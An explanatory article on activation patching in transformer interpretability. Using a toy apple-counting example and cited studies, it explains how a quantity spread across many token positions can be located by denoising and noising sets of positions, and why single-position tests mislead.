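# Noising and denoising many token positions at once to find quantities spread across a transformer's context

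## How a total is spread over token positions, and the two directions of patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry a given piece of information. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces the matching activations with the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its answers.

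Much of the early work looked for information stored in one place. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, through GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the name of the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. A total is harder to locate. In counting, as Dai and Fan (2026) put it in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, "every item adds to the total and no item records it". The information may be spread over many places, in which case testing only one can mislead.

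### Positions, layers and attention

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer adds the result of its computation at every position to that position's vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

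Part of each layer, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on every position separately. Attention moves information between positions. At position i, an attention head computes

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

where each v is a vector that the head computes from the residual stream at one position, and each a is the weight that the position receives. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, obtains the weights from a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. So the output is a weighted average. In models that write text from left to right, the average covers only position i and the positions before it.

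An example prompt consists of "Count the apples:", seven words, and "Answer:". We assume each of the seven words is one token and omit commas between them, which would take up positions of their own. In the clean input, all seven words are "apple", so the right answer is 7. In the corrupted input, the first four are "pear" and the last three are "apple", so the right answer is 3. The last three words are the same in both inputs, so any difference between the two runs at those positions must come from earlier in the prompt.

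The pair is useful only if the model answers 7 for one list and 3 for the other, and the second list is harder. Dai and Fan measured how far 205 models can count identical items and found a median limit of 50. When they mixed the target item with distractors, six open-weight models gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform lists.

### Shares, running totals and copies

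The seven word positions could hold the total in three ways.

In a layout of shares, each position holds only its own contribution, which is 1 for an apple and 0 for a pear. Every run starts like this, because before the first layer a position has received nothing from its neighbours. To read shares, attention at the answer position has to gather from all seven words at once. Equal weights give 7/7 = 1 for the clean list and 3/7, about 0.43, for the corrupted one, and later computation has to scale this fraction back up to a count. The lists need equal length because a list of three apples and nothing else would average 1, just as seven apples do. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves more generally that without information about position and without the left-to-right restriction, attention preserves only the ratio of the tokens, so "10" and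 "1100" look identical.

A head can get around this by ignoring the pears and dividing its weight between the apples and one fixed token, such as a marker at the start of the text. If all of these score equally, the marker receives 1/8 of the weight with seven apples and 1/4 with three. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a small trained network that used the marker's weight as a proxy for the count and reached 99.9% accuracy. However, larger counts are harder to tell apart, because each extra apple changes the marker's weight by less. Going from three apples to four changes it by 0.05, while going from seven to eight changes it by less than 0.014. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that an MLP that inverts such a reciprocal needs a width that grows in proportion to the length of the context. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*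 (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single softmax attention layer with a linear read-out and no normalisation. In its construction, the read-out must stretch the gaps between counts by a factor that grows with the square of the maximum length. Both results concern very shallow networks, so they don't show whether a large language model counts this way.

In a layout of running totals, each position holds the count so far. The clean list gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and the corrupted list gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. A model could build these totals by adding each item's share to its predecessor's count. Each handoff would then take a layer, as Shaffy and colleagues note, because a position cannot read a number that its predecessor is still computing in the same layer. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows that a head with even weights over the earlier positions can instead give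 position i, in one step, the count so far divided by i + 1. At the seventh word (numbering from the start of the list), that is 7/8 in the clean run and 3/8 in the corrupted one.

To read a running total, the answer position must put nearly all its attention weight on the last item, rather than spreading it across the items as it would to read shares. An even average over running totals of 1 to 7 would give 4 instead of 7. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model sums over all the items when it has to answer or reads out a count it has already stored.

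Attention patterns alone do not show whether a model adds up shares of the total from many positions or reads a running count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through a long text. At the answer position, the heads they singled out spread their attention over the equivalent of about 80% of the records, which suggests that the heads were reading shares. But a linear readout could also recover, from the end of each record, roughly how many records had appeared so far.

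In a layout of copies, many positions each hold the finished total. A left-to-right model can only do this late in the prompt. The third of seven apples cannot hold a 7, because its position receives no information from the four apples after it, but the last apple and the tokens of "Answer:" can. Image encoders attend in every direction, and Hasani and colleagues suggest that this is why the most informative part of an image is not always the last object. Copies are the easiest layout to read, since any weighted average of identical numbers is that number.

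A model may well use several of these layouts, with shares in its early layers and running totals or copies in later ones, so any claim about the layout applies to a particular layer.

### Denoising and noising

The clean run is the model's run on the seven-apple list, whose answer the experiment traces. The corrupted run is its run on the three-apple list. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run:

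1. Run the model on the seven-apple list. Record the answer and save the activations.
2. Run it on the three-apple list and record the answer.
3. Run it on the three-apple list again. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved in step 1, and let the model compute everything that follows as usual.
4. Check how far the answer has moved from 3 towards 7.

In noising, we save the corrupted activations from the three-apple list, run the model on the seven-apple list, overwrite the chosen position with its corrupted vector, and check how far the answer falls from 7 towards 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activations suffice to restore the clean behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they were necessary to maintain it. They stress that the two tests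 are not symmetric, and that neither result implies the other.

The normalised effect puts both on one scale. For some measure of the output,

denoising effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

noising effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

In both cases, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it accounted for the whole difference. Meng and colleagues' single vector accounted for 8.7 of 18.6 points, a score of about 0.47.

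Papers measure the effect of a patch in different ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two competing answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the denoising formula to the probability of the right answer. Comparing only "7" with "3" works badly for counts, because a patch can also produce a 4 or a 5. Shan and colleagues instead use an expected count, the average of the numbers 1 to 10 weighted by the probability the model gives each. The apple example also uses the expected count.

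Shan and colleagues also patch in both directions, but they divide the change in error by the true count rather than by the gap between the two runs. With the apple lists, a perfect restoration would score 4/7, or 0.57, on their formula and 1 on the formula above, so the two kinds of percentage are not directly comparable.

The technique descends from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in the noising direction by keeping the prompt fixed and giving chosen neurons or attention heads the values they would take under an edited prompt. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a form of denoising. "Interchange intervention", a term from the work of Atticus Geiger and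 colleagues, is another name for patching.

A matched list corrupts the run by changing only the property under study. Zeros would also corrupt it, but they would wipe out everything at a position, including the fact that it holds an English noun in a list of fruit. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise, a third way to corrupt the run, with a matched input. They repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL and replaced Meng and colleagues' noise with a swap of one subject for another of equal length. The peak effect under noise was two to five times as high as under the swap. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, though they call their evidence tentative.

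### One apple, patched both ways

The table shows the effect of patching a single word at a layer where the layout is complete and the answer position is about to read it. We assume that later layers turn whatever attention gathers into the right number. For copies, we also assume that the model's attention runs in both directions, so that all seven words can hold the total. Each cell gives the change in the answer, with the normalised effect in brackets.

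| What the seven positions hold | Second word, denoising | Second word, noising | Seventh word, denoising | Seventh word, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 3 → 4 (0.25) | 7 → 6 (0.25) | 3 → 3 (0) | 7 → 7 (0) |
| Running totals, all weight on the last item | 3 → 3 (0) | 7 → 7 (0) | 3 → 7 (1) | 7 → 3 (1) |
| Copies, even weights | 3 → 3.6 (0.14) | 7 → 6.4 (0.14) | 3 → 3.6 (0.14) | 7 → 6.4 (0.14) |
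| Copies, more weight on larger counts | 3 → 6.6 (0.90) | 7 → 7.0 (0.00) | 3 → 6.6 (0.90) | 7 → 7.0 (0.00) |

If each position stores its own share of the total, only the four words that differ between the lists matter, and each accounts for a quarter of the gap. The seventh word is "apple" in both lists, so its share is 1 in both. If the positions store running totals instead, only the seventh position matters, because its vector holds a 7 in one run and a 3 in the other.

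The values in the running-total row depend on when the patch is applied and on how the answer position reads the totals. If the patch is applied earlier, while the model is still passing the count from word to word, restoring a 2 at the second word of the corrupted list lets the three later apples raise the total to 5, an effect of 0.5. If the answer position reads the largest running total instead of the last one, noising the seventh word lowers the answer only to 6, because the position of the sixth apple still holds a 6.

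The two rows for copies have the same contents and differ only in how attention weights them. Fixed, even weights give each copy a seventh of the total weight in both noising and denoising. For the last row, suppose that each extra unit of count raises a position's attention score by one. Softmax turns scores into weights exponentially, so a position that holds a 7 receives e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one that holds a 3. A single restored copy among six corrupted ones therefore receives 90% of the weight, and the answer is mostly restored. A single corrupted copy among six clean ones receives 0.3%, and the answer barely changes. A researcher who only noised the words one at a time would score all seven near zero, even though each holds the answer.

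## Why testing one position at a time misleads

The gap between 0.90 and 0.00 for those copies comes from how later computation combines the positions. Two positions, A and B, are enough to produce it, along with a component that takes in both, here called the reader. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an AND reader, which gives the clean output only if both inputs are clean, and an OR reader, which gives it if at least one is. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, which sums its inputs, and builds all three from short formulas. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and x is their sum.

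- The AND reader outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only when both positions are clean.
- The OR reader outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 when either position is clean.
- The ADDER outputs x. Here B contributes 1.5 instead of 1, so the clean output is 2.5.

The table gives the normalised effect of patching each position alone.

| Reader | Denoising A | Denoising B | Noising A | Noising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
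| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the AND reader, restoring A in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run lowers the output. With the OR reader, restoring one position brings back the whole answer, and corrupting one position does nothing because the other still supplies the answer. Only the ADDER gives the same result in both directions.

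In the apple example, shares behave like inputs to an ADDER, and copies behave roughly like inputs to an OR gate when attention favours larger counts. If attention favoured smaller counts, the same copies would behave roughly like inputs to an AND gate. Corrupting a single copy would lower the answer from 7 to 3.4, while restoring a single copy would barely raise it above 3. The AND and OR labels also depend on which run counts as clean. If the three-apple list were the clean input, attention that favours larger counts would produce AND behaviour, because one remaining 7 would move the answer away from 3.

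AND structures also arise when one step feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron uses both words to produce the answer. Noising either word, the head or the neuron disrupts the answer, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Restoring one word leaves the other corrupted, while the neuron's saved value already reflects both. A strong denoising result at one late position therefore doesn't show that the earlier positions were irrelevant.

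### The interaction between a position and everything else

Real readers need not be exact gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a relation that holds for any of them. Before normalisation,

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

where each term in the second line is the output of one run. The interaction is +1 for the AND reader, −1 for the OR reader and 0 for the ADDER. It measures how much the effect of one component depends on the state of the rest of the network.

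They tested this on indirect object identification, a task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the attention head L9H9 had an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference under denoising and 0.294 under noising. It ranked first of the model's 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising.

The disagreement varied widely between tasks. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, but 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction tends to shrink as the clean and corrupted activations get closer together. Comparing a prompt about seven apples with one about three is therefore probably riskier than comparing it with one about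 six.

### Sorting the gates by comparing two circuits

Chen and colleagues use the asymmetry to tell the gates apart. They work with circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and test the connections between components, which they call edges. An edge into a reader plays the same role as position A or B above. They show that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. So they build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and then compare them:

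- An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that appears in both belongs to an ADDER.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same reader in GPT-2 small, 30 times per reader, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDERs, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. This is a better check than more single-edge tests because it directly measures the effect of removing two inputs together.

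Missing OR edges also make results hard to reproduce. Many search methods delete an edge whenever its removal seems harmless, then continue without it. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, such a search deletes A, which makes B necessary, and so keeps only B. In a different order, it would keep only A. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method from different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For indirect objects, with circuits of 5,000 edges, noising alone produced 127 more differences per pair than the combined method when used with ACDC, which searches this way. The gap was 509.5 with EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep, but only 14.5 with EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients while leaving every other edge in place. EAP under noising finds no OR edges, so its circuits don't vary in which ones they include.

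Removing the combined circuits from the model also hurt task performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits included more of the mechanism. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

The comparison depends on how many edges each circuit includes. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, an ADDER edge may appear only in the noising circuit and be mistaken for an AND edge. Chen and colleagues measure this with a misalignment score. For AND gates, the score starts from the extra change in output when a second edge into the same reader is removed after the first. This change should be close to zero for a true AND gate, since removing the first edge already disables it. They then subtract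 the same quantity for a reduced version of the AND set, and a higher result means more misalignment. For OR gates, they compare the full and reduced sets after one removal, subtract the same comparison after two removals, and add 1.5 to keep the score positive.

They fixed the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and the OR score rose when it was much larger. Both scores were acceptable near 100 edges, so they use circuits of roughly equal size throughout. But if the two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, each contains the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the method would give equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the network contained.

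### Causes that hide one another

The problem with OR gates is an old one in philosophy, where it is called overdetermination. On David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal work on neural networks assumes this account. Mueller tests the account on a standard counterexample, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by Lewis's test neither rock caused it to shatter.

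If two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum, removing one while both are active has little effect on the third. Mueller argues that interventions on single components will systematically miss such causes. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a researcher would then miss whole classes of features rather than a random sample.

One objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it. With seven of the evenly weighted copies, each has an effect of 0.14, which is above a threshold of 0.1. With 50 copies, each effect drops to 0.02, and the same threshold would discard all of them, although together they account for the entire answer.

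Mueller recommends both removing a component's activity where it is present and injecting it where it is absent. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a formal reason to do both. In an idealised model with two or more components carrying the same decision, it proves that patching any one of them can flip the decision even though removing any one of them does not.

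It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, which leaves each one detectable. L9H9 may be an example, since it has a large denoising effect and a small noising effect, but the same pattern could arise if other components compensated after L9H9 was noised.

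### Redundancy beforehand and compensation afterwards

If noising A barely changes the answer, A and B may both have held the count all along. Or B may have started contributing only after the patch disabled A. Mueller calls this second case preemption. For example, Suzy's rock hits a bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

Testing in both directions helps find redundancy that is already active in the clean run, since copying B's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer. It doesn't reveal a dormant backup, whose clean activation contains nothing useful to copy. Mueller expects that removing A would at least reveal A, but that holds only if the backup is incomplete. With a perfect backup, removing A wouldn't change the answer.

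In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that measuring single components in the undamaged model may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output in the indirect object task. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads identified in earlier research raised their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To confirm that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

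The label "backup" covers both possibilities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these eight heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report the best-known figure for compensation. They replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred answer. Some of the recovery came from attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so practice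 at coping with missing parts could not explain the effect.

Later measurements don't support 70% as a general rule. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text and compared the drop in the right answer's score with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The repair varied widely between heads and tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the final vector by its size. Removing a head often shrinks the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

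*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair after removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL. Of this, 0.51 logits came from the remaining components contributing more to the answer. Compensation also appeared when the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision, which leaves the heads active, so it isn't specific to setting activations to zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether other components take over when one is removed. Suppose component A adds 10 to the right answer's score and component B always subtracts 0.7 times whatever A adds. Removing A takes away the 10 but also the 7 that B was subtracting, so the score falls by only 3. B appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, although it has followed the same rule throughout. They call such a component a counterweight. In four language models judging statements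 true or false, they gradually varied the strength of a signal and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited.

Their evidence comes mostly from one task, measured at one token, but it makes redundancy and compensation harder to tell apart. A counterweight is present before the patch, as a redundant component would be, but it opposes the answer until the patch is applied. Noising A understates A's contribution whether the cause is redundancy or compensation. These measurements concern heads, layers and neurons, so their percentages need not carry over to token positions. Compensation can still occur there, because any layer after a patched position can respond to the patch.

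### The cost of testing every combination

Patching every combination of positions is feasible only for short prompts. N positions have 2 to the power N subsets, counting the empty one. Seven positions give 128 subsets, twenty give about a million, and fifty give about 1.1 quadrillion. At a thousand runs per second, testing every subset of fifty positions would take more than 35,000 years for one layer, one pair of prompts and one direction of patching.

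Testing every pair among fifty words takes only 1,225 tests, but pair tests can miss the same effects that single-position tests miss. If three positions each hold the answer and the model can use any one of them, noising two of them changes nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set equals the sum of the individual effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more members. Seven positions have 120 such interaction terms, and single-position tests measure none of them.

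The size of a joint effect can also mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same biological pathway, the figure was 0.59. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but an AND reader gives the same pattern, because each removal alone already does all the damage. With an OR reader, the joint effect is larger than the sum, because neither removal alone has any effect.

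Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a compromise. Gong and colleagues instead remove a group already known to matter and rank every other component by how much its effect grows after the removal. The number of runs rises in proportion to the number of candidates. This method picked out the eight backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. But when they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method works only if the researcher starts from the right group.

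A list of identical words may need fewer tests. If the positions play interchangeable roles, the effect depends only on how many a researcher patches, not which ones, so a list of fifty words has only 51 cases, from zero to fifty patched positions. If the model computes a running total, the positions are not interchangeable, because the last item matters far more than the rest.

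## How a set of positions is patched

Patching a set of positions takes the same steps as patching one, except that several vectors change in the same run. For denoising, the procedure is:

1. Match the two inputs token by token, so that each position plays the same role in both.
2. Run the model on both inputs, record both answers and save the clean activations.
3. Choose a layer and a position set S.
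4. Run the model on the corrupted input again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the residual stream at every position in S with the clean vector from that position.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
6. Compute the normalised effect, then repeat with other sets, layers and pairs of inputs.

For noising, the clean and corrupted runs swap roles.

For step 1, the two inputs must line up token by token as well as have the same length. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues patched between sentences with singular and plural subjects. They required every word to start at the same token in both sentences, and every token after the subject to be identical. If a tokeniser kept "apple" whole but split "pear" in two, every patch after that word would land in the wrong place. Images need similar alignment. In *Causality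 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), the shapes that the model counts fill whole squares of the grid into which it cuts the image.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) aligns prompts of unequal length by matching section headings and other markers, then interpolating between them. This suits a fixed template, but in a list it could pair the third item of one input with the fourth item of the other.

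The choice of layer can hide an effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) swaps activations between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, at 12 layers between 2 and 32. In one model, Apertus, moving the fine-tuned version's activations at the text positions into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference between the two versions at layers 2 to 12. The same swap had no effect from layer 14 on, so a test at layer 16 alone would have missed the earlier effect.

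For step 6, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) score the whole answer in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, because a number may take more than one token. They asked two vision-language models to read the value of one bar in a chart, and kept only pairs of charts on which both models answered correctly both times.

### Choosing the positions

The tokens of a counting prompt fall into groups, and patching each group tests something different.

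- The changed words (the first four in the apple lists) differ from the start, and patching them moves more than a count. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that replacing a whole vector can transfer several properties at once, and here the vector also carries the word "apple". Restoring all four before the first layer simply turns the three-apple list into the seven-apple list, so it restores the answer before the model has counted anything.
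- The unchanged words (the last three) can have an effect only if they have gathered information from elsewhere.
- Separators such as commas are also identical in both inputs. They have little meaning of their own, so a model could plausibly use them to store a running total.
- A question placed before the list cannot hold anything about the list in a left-to-right model. A question placed after it can.
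- The final token is where the model produces its answer. In late layers, patching it alone may restore everything.

Niu and colleagues changed the height of a single bar by one tick on the axis, so the top of the bar differed between the charts and the body did not. In InternVL3.5, one of the models they tested, restoring the tokens around the top had an effect of 0.94. Restoring the body had an effect of 0.49, although the body covered about twice as many tokens (11.1 against 5.3 on average). The body may have had an effect because the image encoder spread information about the height down the bar. But some of the 0.49 could come from tokens on the border, which count as both top and body because the selection rule includes any token that overlaps a region by even one pixel.

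To find out how many positions matter, a researcher enlarges S step by step in a chosen order. Adding words from the left follows the order in which a left-to-right model accumulates information, while adding them from the right starts with the positions that can attend to most of the list. This choice can change the shape of the curve. If the words hold completed running totals and the answer position reads the last one, denoising from the left has no effect until the seventh word, while denoising from the right restores the whole answer at the first step.

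Random order favours neither end, but it needs several draws because any one draw may happen to include or miss an important position. Greedy search tries every remaining position at each step and keeps the one that raises the effect most, which takes 28 runs for seven words and 1,275 for fifty. With an AND reader, no single position helps at first, so the search has no basis for choosing. Greedy search also favours sets that happen to work on the pairs used in the search, so the researcher should test the final set on new pairs. Niu and colleagues did this for layers in one experiment, choosing them with 100 queries and measuring with 400 queries about other charts.

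### Why noising the rest repeats the experiment

If the patches replace whole residual streams at one layer, denoising a set of positions S is the same experiment as noising every other position. Both produce the same state at that layer, H(S), which has clean vectors at the positions in S and corrupted vectors everywhere else.

- Denoising S starts from the corrupted run and puts clean vectors into S. The result is H(S).
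- Noising the rest starts from the clean run and puts corrupted vectors everywhere outside S. The result is also H(S).

In a standard transformer, each layer computes its output only from the vectors that the previous layer left behind, as the equations in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) set out. Everything after the patch therefore depends on H(S) alone, and the two runs must give the same output. The denoising effect measures how far this output lies from the corrupted one, and the noising effect how far it lies from the clean one, both as fractions of the same gap. The two fractions add up to 1, so

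noising effect of the rest = 1 − denoising effect of S

In the apple lists, for example, when seven copies of the total had even weights, restoring one of them raised the answer from 3 to 3.6, an effect of 0.14. Noising the other six in the clean run also leaves one clean copy among six corrupted ones, but the answer falls from 7 to 3.6, an effect of 0.86.

Denoising a set of positions S gives the same result as noising its complement, provided that the two together cover every position that matters. The 128 denoising runs for a seven-word list therefore also give all 128 noising results, which halves the work. If a researcher denoises the first three positions and then noises all the others, the second run only checks that the code works.

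This does not contradict Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that the two directions are not symmetric, because the warning concerns noising and denoising of the same set. Swapping S and the rest in the identity gives

noising effect of S = 1 − denoising effect of the rest

The noising effect of S is 1 minus the denoising effect of the other positions, so it equals the denoising effect of S only if the two denoising effects add up to 1. With the AND reader, restoring A or B alone gives 0, so noising A gives 1 − 0 = 1. The gap between the noising and denoising effects is the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs.

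So at a single layer, showing that clean vectors at S are enough to restore the answer is the same as showing that clean vectors anywhere else are unnecessary. Testing whether clean vectors at S are themselves necessary takes another run.

### Where the identity fails

The identity holds only if everything later layers use passes through the patched layer, at positions the researcher has assigned either to S or to the rest. Several common designs don't meet this condition.

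Patching single heads or sublayers can break the identity because it replaces only part of what a position carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) overwrites the outputs of chosen attention heads at chosen positions while the other heads, the other positions and all MLPs run as usual. Suppose the residual stream already carries 60% of the difference between two runs, and one head adds the other 40%. Denoising that head at every position has an effect of 0.4. S then contains every position, so noising the positions outside S has an effect of 0, but the identity requires 0.6.

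The same problem affects any patch that changes only some of what later layers receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many forms of patching, down to single neurons, as replacing a subspace of the network's activity. Everything outside that subspace still comes from the run that receives the patch. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes edge patching, which changes a component's output for only one of the later components that use it, while the others receive the original value.

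Patching a window of layers causes a different problem. Niu and colleagues patch the same positions across two or four neighbouring layers as well as at single layers. Suppose a window covers the layers in which a model passes a running total along the apple list. Denoising the first four words fixes their totals at the clean values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The totals at the last three words can still change, so they continue to 7, and the effect is 1. Noising the last three words in the clean run fixes their totals at the corrupted values of 1, 2 and 3. The answer falls to 3, so this effect is also 1, although the identity predicts 0.

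Pinning S at every layer up to the output is the extreme case. If S then includes the final token, denoising restores the answer whatever else S contains, because that token's last vector determines the output. Noising the positions outside S leaves the final token unpinned, and it may well attend to the corrupted words.

Many experiments divide up only the list or the image and leave the question and the final token alone. Those tokens then come from the corrupted run in denoising and from the clean run in noising. *Getting to the Point* (2026) shows how much this matters. While a model counted the objects in an image, the researchers replaced the vectors of all image tokens at one layer with those from another image and left all other tokens unchanged. In early and middle layers, the model almost never kept its original answer. In the final layers, it kept that answer nearly 100% of the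 time, presumably because other tokens already held the count. Patching the entire image in the final layers has an effect near 0, although the identity would require 1.

Zhang and colleagues leave the first and last tokens of the prompt unpatched. Omitting the first token is harmless in a left-to-right model, because that token attends to no other and is the same in both runs. Omitting a question that comes before the list is also harmless, because its tokens can't attend to the list. But omitting the last token can affect the result, because it may already hold part of the answer when the patch is applied.

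Attention uses keys, which help determine how much weight each position receives, and values, which hold what the head reads there. In some models, later layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers instead of computing them from the current residual stream. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last 18 of the 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B do this. From layer 23 on (counting from 0), only the final position's residual stream therefore affects later computation. Patching list items there has no effect in either direction, even if the model still reads their count through the older keys and values. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the count has moved to the final token. This is a practical risk because Gemma-4-E4B is one of the two models in which Shan and colleagues studied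 counting.

The identity also fails for the swaps in *Represented but misread*, but for a different reason. The two runs come from models with different weights, so even the same mixture of vectors would lead to different outputs.

### Online and offline patching

In online patching, the patch affects later computation as the model runs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run this way. The model computes its vectors in order, but at each location on the researcher's list, it uses the supplied vector instead of the computed one. Any later vector can depend on the replacement, even at positions the researcher did not patch.

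In offline patching, the researcher first runs the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and saves the activations. The researcher then combines the saved activations for the list at every layer, using clean ones for the words in S and corrupted ones for the others. The model then recomputes only the tokens after the list, which attend to these combined activations. Patching one word in the list therefore doesn't change the activations at the other words.

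The two methods can give different answers for the same word. In online patching, restoring a 2 at the second word while the corrupted list is still passing its running total along raises the answer from 3 to 5. In offline patching, the later words keep their saved totals of 1, 2 and 3, so if the answer position reads the last one, the answer stays at 3 and the effect is 0. Online patching therefore measures a position's contribution by any route, while offline patching includes only what the answer position reads from it directly.

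Offline patching also satisfies the complement identity for the words in the list. Denoising S and noising the other words produce the same record, and the tokens that attend to it start out identical in both cases. The identity fails when the researcher fixes only the activations at S and lets those at the other words change in response.

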